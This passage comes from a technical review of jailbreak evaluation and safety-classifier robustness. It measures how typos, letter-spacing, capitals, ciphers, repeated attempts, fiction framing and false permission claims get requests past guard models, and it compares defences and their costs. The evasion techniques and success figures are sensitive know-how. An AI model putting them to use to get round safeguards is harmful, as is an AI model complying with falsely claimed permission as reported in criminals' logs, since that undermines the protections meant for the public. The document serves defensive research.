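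The repeated-attempt formula shows why the number of attempts can affect a score more than the perturbation does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2. With one reply per request, none of their three graders counted a success. With 100 replies per request, the strictest grader found at least one success for half the requests.

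Giving attacks different numbers of attempts can also reverse their ranking. On another model, Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords a request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies per request, while one that uses a fictional story succeeded on 32% with only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five replies, the rewording attack succeeded on 16% of requests and the story attack on 66%. They also reduced the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

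Perturbation strength is easy to overlook because studies use the same name for very different amounts of damage. Brittlebench's default setting puts typos in about half of all words. Zhu and colleagues changed a tenth of the words, and David and colleagues changed about 3.3 characters per message in their main test. When Romanou and colleagues increased the number of typos, the accuracy of two models fell fairly steadily, whereas adding more padding had irregular effects. Scores at several strengths are therefore more useful than a single score.

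Combining two perturbations can do much more damage than either does alone. Some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on exam questions by up to about 45%. The order in which edits are applied also matters, even when they are harmless. For example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", while joining them first gives "Helloworld".

For classifiers and probes, the tester also has to decide what to do with the threshold. Suppose a classifier's threshold allows 1% false alarms on clean text. On perturbed text it catches 92% of harmful messages, but also flags 8% of harmless ones. If the tester raises the threshold until false alarms are back at 1%, the classifier catches only 75%. The 92% describes how the installed classifier would behave, and the 75% describes how well its scores still separate harmful from harmless messages. (These numbers are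 invented.)

A tester who used only harmful messages, as HateCheck's spelling tests do, would see the 92% but not the false alarms, and might conclude that the classifier is robust. Testing harmless messages with the same perturbations reveals the false alarms. These messages need to cover subjects similar to those of the harmful ones, because a classifier can easily separate dangerous chemistry from cake recipes.

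### Does the meaning survive?

A changed decision counts as an error only if the correct answer stays the same. Romanou and colleagues checked this for typos, missing common words, merged words and split words. Three experts judged a sample, and GPT-5 judged 2,400 pairs and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. GPT-5 agreed with the experts 94% of the time. In the failures, the perturbation damaged words or symbols that carried the logic of the question, such as "greater than".

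This 99.8% success rate is not directly comparable with the result of Tran's test, in which a judge found the same meaning in only 74% of word-level edits. Romanou and colleagues checked whether the correct answer was still the same, while Tran checked whether the whole message still meant the same. They also used different texts, and Tran had only six. A safety test should check whether the edited text is still a harmful request for the same thing.

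A language model may also misjudge heavily perturbed text, because it could have the same weakness that the test measures. Tran's judge gave low scores to edits such as look-alike characters, although a person would still read the same words. Dropping every pair that such a judge rejects would remove many of the hardest cases for models, so people should check at least a sample of the strongest perturbations.

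A test can preserve a question's meaning and still measure something other than understanding. Brittlebench's word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score on a set of programming tasks from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied broken words from the prompt into their programs, such as "numbe r" for a variable called "number", so the programs no longer ran even though their logic was often still correct.

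### Can an automatic grader be trusted?

A classifier's decisions can be counted directly, but a grader must judge whether a chat model's replies are harmful. The crudest method searches for phrases that usually appear in refusals and counts every reply without one as a successful attack. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared this and other methods with human judgement. Five people rated 1,361 replies, and the researchers took the median rating on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful).

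| Grader | Average bias | Average error, all replies | Average error, replies people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

A positive bias means that a grader rates attacks as more successful than people do. The search for refusal phrases overestimated the attacks' success by almost half the scale, and its ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to run opposite to the human ranking. OpenAI's moderation service had a fairly small error overall, but only because most replies were harmless. On replies that people rated as at least partly harmful, it was the least accurate of the five graders.

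The 96.0% and 2.7% results come from the same kind of problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Searching for refusal phrases gave 96.0%, while a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such replies contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker.

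Graders differ in which kinds of attack they count as successful, as well as in how strict they are. A third grader, a fine-tuned classifier, counted 62.7% of the translation attacks as successful but none of the attacks that used a fictional story, while the Qwen3 grader counted 37.3% of those story attacks. Each grader's error rate cannot be known without human labels for the individual replies. Souly and colleagues checked a different model against human judgments, so their accuracy figures do not apply to the Qwen3 grader.

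Formatting perturbations may also cause grading errors. If a model copies the user's letter-spacing and writes "I c a n n o t h e l p", a search for "I cannot help" will miss the refusal and count the attack as a success. A language-model grader may also misread a perturbed request. Testers can make this less likely by showing the grader the clean version of the request. None of these studies measured how often either error occurs.

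### Answers that are useless to an attacker

Souly and colleagues' grader scores how useful a reply would be, in addition to whether the model refused. It rates how specific and how convincing the reply is from 1 to 5, converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and combines them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other reply, so a refusal always scores zero. If a reply is not a refusal and is rated 4 for specificity and 2 for conviction, those ratings convert to 0.75 and 0.25, which average to a score of 0.5. A vague, incoherent reply scores close to zero even though the model did not refuse.

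The researchers suspected that attacks often make a model less capable as well as more willing to answer. A reply to a harmful request reflects both effects, so the researchers ran two experiments with 37 attacks to separate them. In one, they applied the attacks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model without safety training that was already willing to answer. In the other, they applied the attacks to harmless exam questions sent to GPT-4o. In both, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make the answers worse.

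*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this loss with questions that have known answers. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B had an instruction to refuse maths problems, and jailbreaks then got it to answer them. The "tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost in the process:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / normal accuracy

A fall from 60% to 12%, for example, is a tax of 80%. On the hardest problems, the tax was more than 80% for one attack and more than 40% for two others. The tax did not consistently rise with difficulty, and for two of the attacks it was highest on school arithmetic.

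These attacks reworded or translated the requests, so their taxes are not estimates for typos or letter-spacing. The same method would work for formatting perturbations, though. It would probably find almost no tax for lower case, which barely affects answers to harmless questions. Random characters after every letter would probably leave an attacker with a wrong answer often, because they reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy on harmless arithmetic problems by more than half.

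A low average score across attacks can hide a serious weakness, because an attacker who can recognise a useful answer needs only one attack that works. Most of the 37 attacks in Souly and colleagues' comparison produced poor answers, but when the researchers chose the best attack for each request, the average score was 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.96 for Llama 3.1 70B, both models from 2024.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

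Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) analyses records that criminals left behind while using AI models, including histories of prompts to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. Usually, the user simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Other users claimed to own the target system or described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. Some split a harmful task into parts that looked harmless separately.

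Some of the quoted prompts contain careless misspellings, such as "reipen", but nothing suggests that the writers meant to evade a safeguard. A test with a few accidental typos is more realistic for these users than one with a symbol after every letter. Tests that include false claims of permission would be more relevant still.

The analysis can't establish how common formatting attacks are overall. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers exposed the files by accident, so the sample may leave out more careful attackers. Cisco Talos also does not give the share of prompts or users for each method. The logs come mostly from coding tools, while people trying to get hateful messages past a moderation filter may have more reason to change the spelling.

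Attackers' methods also depend on the safeguards they face. If a model complies when users simply claim to have permission, attackers don't need to disguise their text, but they could start doing so once models stop accepting such claims. A developer therefore has reason to test both the methods attackers use now and those they could easily try next, and to report the results separately.

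## Which countermeasures work, and what do they cost?

Invisible characters, odd capitals and letter-spacing are fairly easy to undo or detect before a safeguard processes a message. Typos and informal wording are harder, and training a classifier to handle them tends to produce more false alarms. A system therefore also needs defences that work when its safeguards misclassify a request, such as checking the reply and limiting repeated attempts.

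### Normalising the text

Normalisation happens before any model reads the message. If somebody types "my young dog" with one space between letters and two between words, a program can restore the phrase exactly by deleting the single spaces and then shortening each double space to one. Many programs shorten all runs of spaces first, which erases the word boundaries, so deleting the single spaces leaves "myyoungdog". The program would then need a dictionary to divide it, and even with a dictionary there is no way to tell whether "n o w h e r e" means "nowhere" or "now here".

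The same operations damage some ordinary text. Converting "They told US customers first" to lower case gives "they told us customers first", which has a different meaning. Joining single letters turns "vitamins A C E" into "vitamins ACE", and a spelling corrector may replace an unusual surname with a common word. A developer can avoid most of this harm by giving the normalised copy only to the safeguard and the original to the chat model.

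Oblakov and colleagues' measurements of their Russian guard model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, show how much case folding (converting all text to lower case) could help. The released model has no normaliser, but lower-casing a randomly capitalised request gives the same text as lower-casing the original. Their results for lower-case requests therefore also predict how the model would perform with folding.

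| Request as sent | Misses, unfolded | Misses, folded | False alarms, unfolded | False alarms, folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.1% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Full capitals | 7.0% | 4.6% | 17.3% | 3.3% |
| Random capitals | 13.6% | 4.6% | 19.3% | 3.3% |

Case folding would remove nearly all the damage from capitals, which training on random capitals had not done. It would also raise the miss rate on clean requests by half a point.

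*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a typical way for a detector of AI-written text to handle look-alike and invisible characters. The program replaces look-alikes using a table, standardises quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and shortens runs of spaces. Normalising text at the time of use was an effective defence, but normalising the training texts as well was a mistake because it removed the perturbed examples the detector could have learned from.

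Normalisation steps that are harmless in English can damage other languages. Stripping accents would turn the Kikuyu vowels "ĩ" and "ũ" into "i" and "u". The speech-recognition project *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) had to protect these letters before lower-casing its text. It also rejected any line whose damaged characters it could not restore without guessing. Invisible spaces can mark possible word breaks in Thai and Khmer, which don't put visible spaces between words. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans scanned books, removes them anyway because scanning software inserts them inconsistently. It applies its harsher normalisation only to temporary copies used to find duplicate passages.

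None of these steps corrects typos. In *NormDetect* (2026), also about AI-written text, normalisation did not change the share of misspelled texts that a detector caught. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same limit for robots that follow written commands. Spelling correction repaired many errors in the commands, but it missed words containing digits or punctuation and sometimes replaced a rare but valid object name with a more common word. Matching each command to the nearest one on an approved list worked best. This suits a robot with a fixed set of tasks but not a chatbot, which has no such list.

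### Robust word recognition

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton placed a small neural network in front of a classifier to correct misspelled words. The network predicted each intended word from the surrounding words and from the word's first letter, last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between, so swapping two inner letters did not change the network's input. When the network did not recognise a word, the system could pass the word on unchanged, replace it with a neutral one or use a second network with broader training.

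"Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition" tested a word recogniser that corrects misspellings before the text reaches the classifier, in this case a BERT model that judged whether film reviews were positive. Changing one carefully chosen character per review cut the model's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word recogniser restored it to 75%. The recogniser did better than ordinary spelling checkers and than training the classifier on misspelled text.

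The design assumes that spaces separate words, so letter-spacing would defeat it unless another program joined the letters first. It also has to choose one reading of each word, and if it chooses wrongly, the classifier never sees the original word. A language model can now restore text more flexibly, as one did with Zhuo and colleagues' noisy arithmetic problems, but this requires an extra model call for each message, and some of the restorations contain errors.

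### Counting characters per token

A filter can also look for signs that a text is unusual without trying to read it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use the fact that a tokenizer has long tokens for common words and only short ones for rare strings:

characters per token = number of characters in the text / number of tokens

The filter flags a text whose ratio of characters to tokens falls below a threshold. For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. When every letter is moved three places along the alphabet (a Caesar cipher), the passage takes 294 tokens and the ratio drops to 2.1, below this tokenizer's threshold of 2.92.

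The test used 19,816 English prompts and five encoded versions of each: Caesar cipher, reversed text, leetspeak, binary digits and Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With four tokenizers, the filter separated clean from encoded prompts with an accuracy of 99.1% to 99.8% for each encoding. It worked on passages of only about three tokens.

Those results are probably a little optimistic, since Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds using the same prompts they tested the filter on. They don't report false alarms separately, but the accuracy figures put an upper limit on them. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter misclassified 0.4% of a set of prompts that was half clean and half Base64, so it flagged at most 0.8% of the clean ones. The error rate was the same for three other encodings, which suggests that most errors were false alarms on the same clean prompts.

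The study did not test letter spacing, typos or case changes, but the example token splits of the dog question suggest how the filter would handle them. The thresholds ranged from 2.69 to 2.92.

| Version | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 28 | 7 | 4.0 | No |
| Letter-spaced | 45 | 23 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Randomly capitalised | 28 | 15 | 1.9 | Yes |
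| Misspelled | 28 | 9 | 3.1 | No |

Fully letter-spaced text should always fall below the threshold. Tokenizers normally don't merge letters across spaces, so each token contains at most one letter and the space before it, which keeps the ratio at or below 2. Invisible characters between letters would lower it further.

The filter is less certain to catch case changes. The speech would need 64% more tokens to fall below the threshold. In Dillitzer and colleagues' prompts, full capitals added only 7.7% and one arrangement of alternating case added 22.7%, so a message in either style would pass, although alternating case more than doubles the token count of the dog question. A few typos in a long message would hardly change the ratio. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest running the filter on a short window that slides along the text, which would catch a small encoded passage. They give no false-alarm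 rate for this version, and names and serial numbers could easily trigger it.

Program code is also likely to cause false alarms, because it contains brackets, numbers, short variable names and sometimes legitimate Base64. The study does not report results for code separately.

The filter fails on Chinese and Arabic because even normal text in these languages has few characters per token. To fix this, the researchers use the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model trained mostly on English. It splits many non-Latin characters into several tokens, each of which becomes at least one character when decoded alone. The Chinese greeting 你好吗, for example, has three characters but takes six tokens. The decoded pieces are therefore longer in total than the original text, which lets the filter distinguish an unfamiliar script from a cipher. The study does not test perturbed text in those scripts. It also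 leaves out languages such as Swahili, which use Latin letters but have fewer whole words in most tokenizer vocabularies, so their speakers might get more false alarms.

The filter adds almost no computation, because the system has to tokenize the message anyway. But it flags unusual text whether or not it is harmful, so blocking everything it flags would block harmless puzzles and pasted data. A better use is to decide which messages need normalisation or a slower classifier.

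### Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer

After letter-spacing defeated the original Prompt-Guard, Meta changed how the classifier splits text. hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's documentation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a modified tokenizer that should resist inserted spaces and fragmented tokens, but does not explain the modification. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* lists two versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and recommends the smaller one for English text on limited hardware.

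In Meta's own test, at a 1% false positive rate, the larger new model caught 97.5% of English attacks, up from 21.2% for the original. The smaller one caught 88.7% and took 19 milliseconds per message, compared with 92 for the larger one. But in the model card, Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective and reports no separate result for the tokenizer. The new version also has a narrower task, since it flags only explicit attempts to override a model's instructions.

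An independent test in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) gave a much worse result. It compared detectors at their default thresholds on a general set of attacks, on the 405 of those attacks disguised with leetspeak, look-alike characters or invisible characters, and on 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as computer security.

| Detector | All attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
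|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 36.9% | 32.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 42.0% | 48.4% | 18.0% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 90.6% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% |

Prompt Guard 2 missed most attacks, disguised or not, partly because only 29% of the attacks in the collection were direct attempts to override instructions. It was also the only one of the four to catch a slightly smaller share of the disguised attacks than of the whole set. Shire and Kim did not test letter-spacing, so no one has yet independently measured the weakness that the new tokenizer was meant to fix.

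### Training on perturbed examples

A developer can also add perturbed copies of known examples to a classifier's training data, which teaches it to handle those particular perturbations well. Shire and Kim trained their own DeBERTa detector on data that included all three of their disguises, and it caught 98.7% of the disguised test attacks. But it also flagged 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. By changing the threshold, they could lower this rate only to 23% while keeping the F1 score, a measure of overall accuracy, at 0.95 or higher.

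The altered copies should include replies as well as harmless messages. Without the harmless messages, the classifier may learn that odd spelling means danger. When Oblakov and colleagues removed altered replies from the training data in one experiment, false alarms rose for seven of eight kinds of altered harmless text, and detection of harmful requests did not improve. The method takes little computing power. Altered examples made up 8% of the 464,092 in the final training set, and training took about five and a half hours on one A100 graphics processor. The finished classifier needed 14 milliseconds per message, compared with 153 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

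The larger drawback is the trade-off between misses and false alarms, which six extra rounds of training did not remove. However, David and colleagues' activation probe improved with training on typos without getting worse on clean text.

It is unclear how well such training works against perturbations the developer did not foresee. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard model trained with typos, character noise and leetspeak, but does not separate their effect from that of the other training data. Results on public prompts can also overstate robustness, since the guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* did far worse on new ones.

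If the classifier is a general language model, the developer can tell it to expect disguised text. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested this on Chinese moderation tasks. The instruction raised accuracy from 67.0% to 78.0% when characters were broken into component parts, and from 54.8% to 63.0% when symbols from other scripts replaced them. The instruction requires no training, but it could make a model more likely to flag harmless text with odd spelling.

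### Training for consistent judgements

A guard model can learn to give texts with the same meaning the same safety score, without anyone labelling them as safe or unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained guard models this way on reworded chatbot replies. Before this training, one model rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 98% likely to be safe, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 41%.

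For each reply, a language model wrote several rewordings and discarded those that changed the meaning. The guard model scored the rest, and the researchers chose a common target from the scores. Training then reduced the average distance from that target:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the scores of the n rewordings and t is the target. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 with a target of 0.8 give a loss of (0.1 + 0 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.17.

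The choice of target matters because a model that calls everything safe is perfectly consistent. Using the average score as the target pushed the models in that direction and made them less accurate. Pinneri and Louizos therefore based the target on how the scores were spread. If most rewordings scored low and a few scored much higher, they set the target near the low group so that those lenient scores could not pull the others up.

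The flip rate below is the share of replies for which at least one rewording changed the verdict, averaged over replies that the model first rated unsafe, uncertain and safe. Accuracy was measured on a separate test with human labels.

| Guard model (billions of parameters) | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
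| Llama Guard 3 (1) | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8) | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2) | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma (9) | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma (2) | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

These averages make flips look more common than they are in practice, because they weight the three groups equally and fewer than 1% of the replies first rated safe changed verdict. The improvement carried over only partly to styles not seen in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. For the larger Granite Guardian, flips among replies first rated safe rose from 18.9% to 26.9% in those styles.

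Consistency training should suit formatting perturbations, since a few lines of code can produce any number of respaced or recapitalised copies. But the study tested only rewordings of replies, so its results do not show that it helps with letter-spaced requests. If the target shared by all the copies is wrong, training will make the model consistently wrong.

### Randomised tokenization and byte-level models

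The remaining option on the input side is to change how the model receives text. Randomised tokenization keeps the usual vocabulary but varies how words are split during training. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2020) randomly skipped some of the tokenizer's merges, so a model might see "young" whole one time and as "y" plus "oung" the next. This improved translation by up to 2.3 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The training texts become only somewhat longer, but the developer has to retrain the model.

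Randomised tokenization should help a classifier recognise a word that has been split into pieces. It would help less when a letter is wrong, and it doesn't train the model to ignore typed spaces, because the tokenizer still treats each space as a word boundary. Evidence from translation doesn't establish how a safety classifier would respond to letter spacing.

Byte-level models use the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, instead of a learned vocabulary. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, so a typo changes one input rather than how a whole word is split. In *Going Deeper With Memories*, Khadangi (2026) trained five such models with about 100 million parameters each, including a new design called DeepMem, and tested them on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the best of four endings to a passage and guessing scores 25%.

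| Byte-level model | Clean | Letter-spaced | Full capitals | Random capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 28.8% | 25.9% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| FastWeight | 30.0% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 28.6% |
| BLT | 28.8% | 26.0% | 28.7% | 27.4% |
| AU-Net | 28.6% | 26.1% | 28.4% | 27.6% |
| DeepMem | 30.3% | 26.9% | 29.8% | 29.2% |

The losses look small only because the models barely beat guessing on clean text. Letter-spacing removed about two-thirds of DeepMem's advantage over guessing and three-quarters of the plain transformer's, while random capitals removed about a fifth and two-fifths, respectively. Reading bytes therefore did not make these models immune to spacing. All five models were byte-level, so the experiment can't show whether byte-level models are more robust than those with ordinary tokens.

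Byte-level models need more compute because English text has about four times as many bytes as tokens. Designs such as DeepMem shorten the sequence inside the model, but DeepMem processed text at 81% of the speed of the plain byte-level transformer. Larger models may be more robust to perturbations, as they were when Zhuo and colleagues split text into single characters.

### Checking the reply

A classifier that checks the chat model's reply does not need to decode the request, so it can still work when the request is letter-spaced and the reply is in normal spelling. It protects less well if the harm is clear only from the request.

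However, output classifiers are no more accurate than input classifiers. In Oblakov and colleagues' Russian comparison, 14 of 15 guard models missed a larger share of harmful replies than of altered harmful requests.

| Guard model (billions of parameters) | Altered harmful requests missed | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6) | 13% | 16% | 3% |
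| Qwen3Guard (8) | 15% | 26% | 0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8) | 21% | 43% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 38% | 66% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12) | 16% | 69% | 5% |

The test had only 61 harmful replies, and the models classified them without seeing the requests, which probably made the task harder. The false-alarm rate also varies greatly with the kind of reply. On a separate set of replies to jailbreak attempts, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 40 of 71 harmless ones, including 22 refusals.

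An output check can catch harmful exchanges that the input check misses. If Qwen3Guard checked both requests and replies at the miss rates in the table, and its errors on the two were independent, about 4% of harmful exchanges would pass both checks (15% of 26%). The real figure would probably be higher, since a subject that is hard to recognise in a request may also be hard to recognise in a reply.

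A developer also can't assume that the best input classifier is the best output classifier. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to the text that guard models had to judge. gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was the second most stable at judging requests but the least stable at judging replies. Output checks also add delay, because the system must hold back the reply until the classifier has read it or risk showing part of a harmful answer.

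We lack direct measurements of how the classifiers in the largest commercial chatbots handle spacing, typos or capitals, including for the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The closest substitute is the set of results for open guard models in Oblakov and colleagues' September 2026 comparison.

### Limiting repeated attempts

A cap on the number of messages limits the chance that someone succeeds by sending many altered versions of a request, and it doesn't require a model to interpret the text. A cap on flagged messages is more precise. It relies on a classifier, but the classifier doesn't have to catch every version.

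Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the altered versions of a harmful request, and the chat model answers 5% of those that get through. Each attempt then has a 0.5% chance of success. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. If the system suspends the account after three flags, the chance falls to about 1.6%, because most people would reach the third flag after three or four attempts. (These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that attempts are independent.)

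The same rule could suspend innocent users. With a false alarm rate of 1%, an ordinary user would reach three flags after about 300 messages on average. At the rate measured for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, someone who writes about sensitive subjects in random capitals would reach three flags after about 16. Flags should therefore expire or lead to human review, which costs money. Limits are less effective when one person controls many accounts, and they do not apply to open models that people run on their own computers.

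### The defences compared

| Defence | Perturbations covered | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining spaced letters | Letter-spacing, best with visible word gaps | Worked examples only | Merges real single letters; ambiguous without word gaps |
| Folding case | All case changes | Strong for one Russian guard model | Loses distinctions such as "US" and "us" |
| Replacing look-alikes, deleting invisible characters | Both kinds of character | Good, from detectors of AI-written text | Can damage accents and non-Latin scripts |
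| Spelling correction and word recognition | Typos | Good on film reviews; not tested on guard models | Changes rare names; may need another model |
| Characters per token | Ciphers and leetspeak; probably letter-spacing | Over 99% accuracy on five encodings | Almost no computation; false alarms likely on code and some languages |
| Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer | Inserted spaces, fragmented tokens | No separate test | No added delay over the original |
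| Training on perturbed examples | Those in the training data | Good for known perturbations | More false alarms; retraining |
| Consistency training | Rewordings; possibly formatting | Flip rates fell by 45% to 81% | Retraining; can reinforce wrong verdicts |
| Randomised tokenization | Words split into pieces | Translation only | Retraining the model |
| Byte-level models | Capitals, and spacing only partly | Small models near chance | Longer sequences; a new model |
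| Output checks | Any, if the reply is in normal text | Mixed; many harmful replies missed | Delay and some blocked harmless replies |
| Attempt limits | Any that need many attempts | Arithmetic, not field tests | Suspended innocent users; human review |
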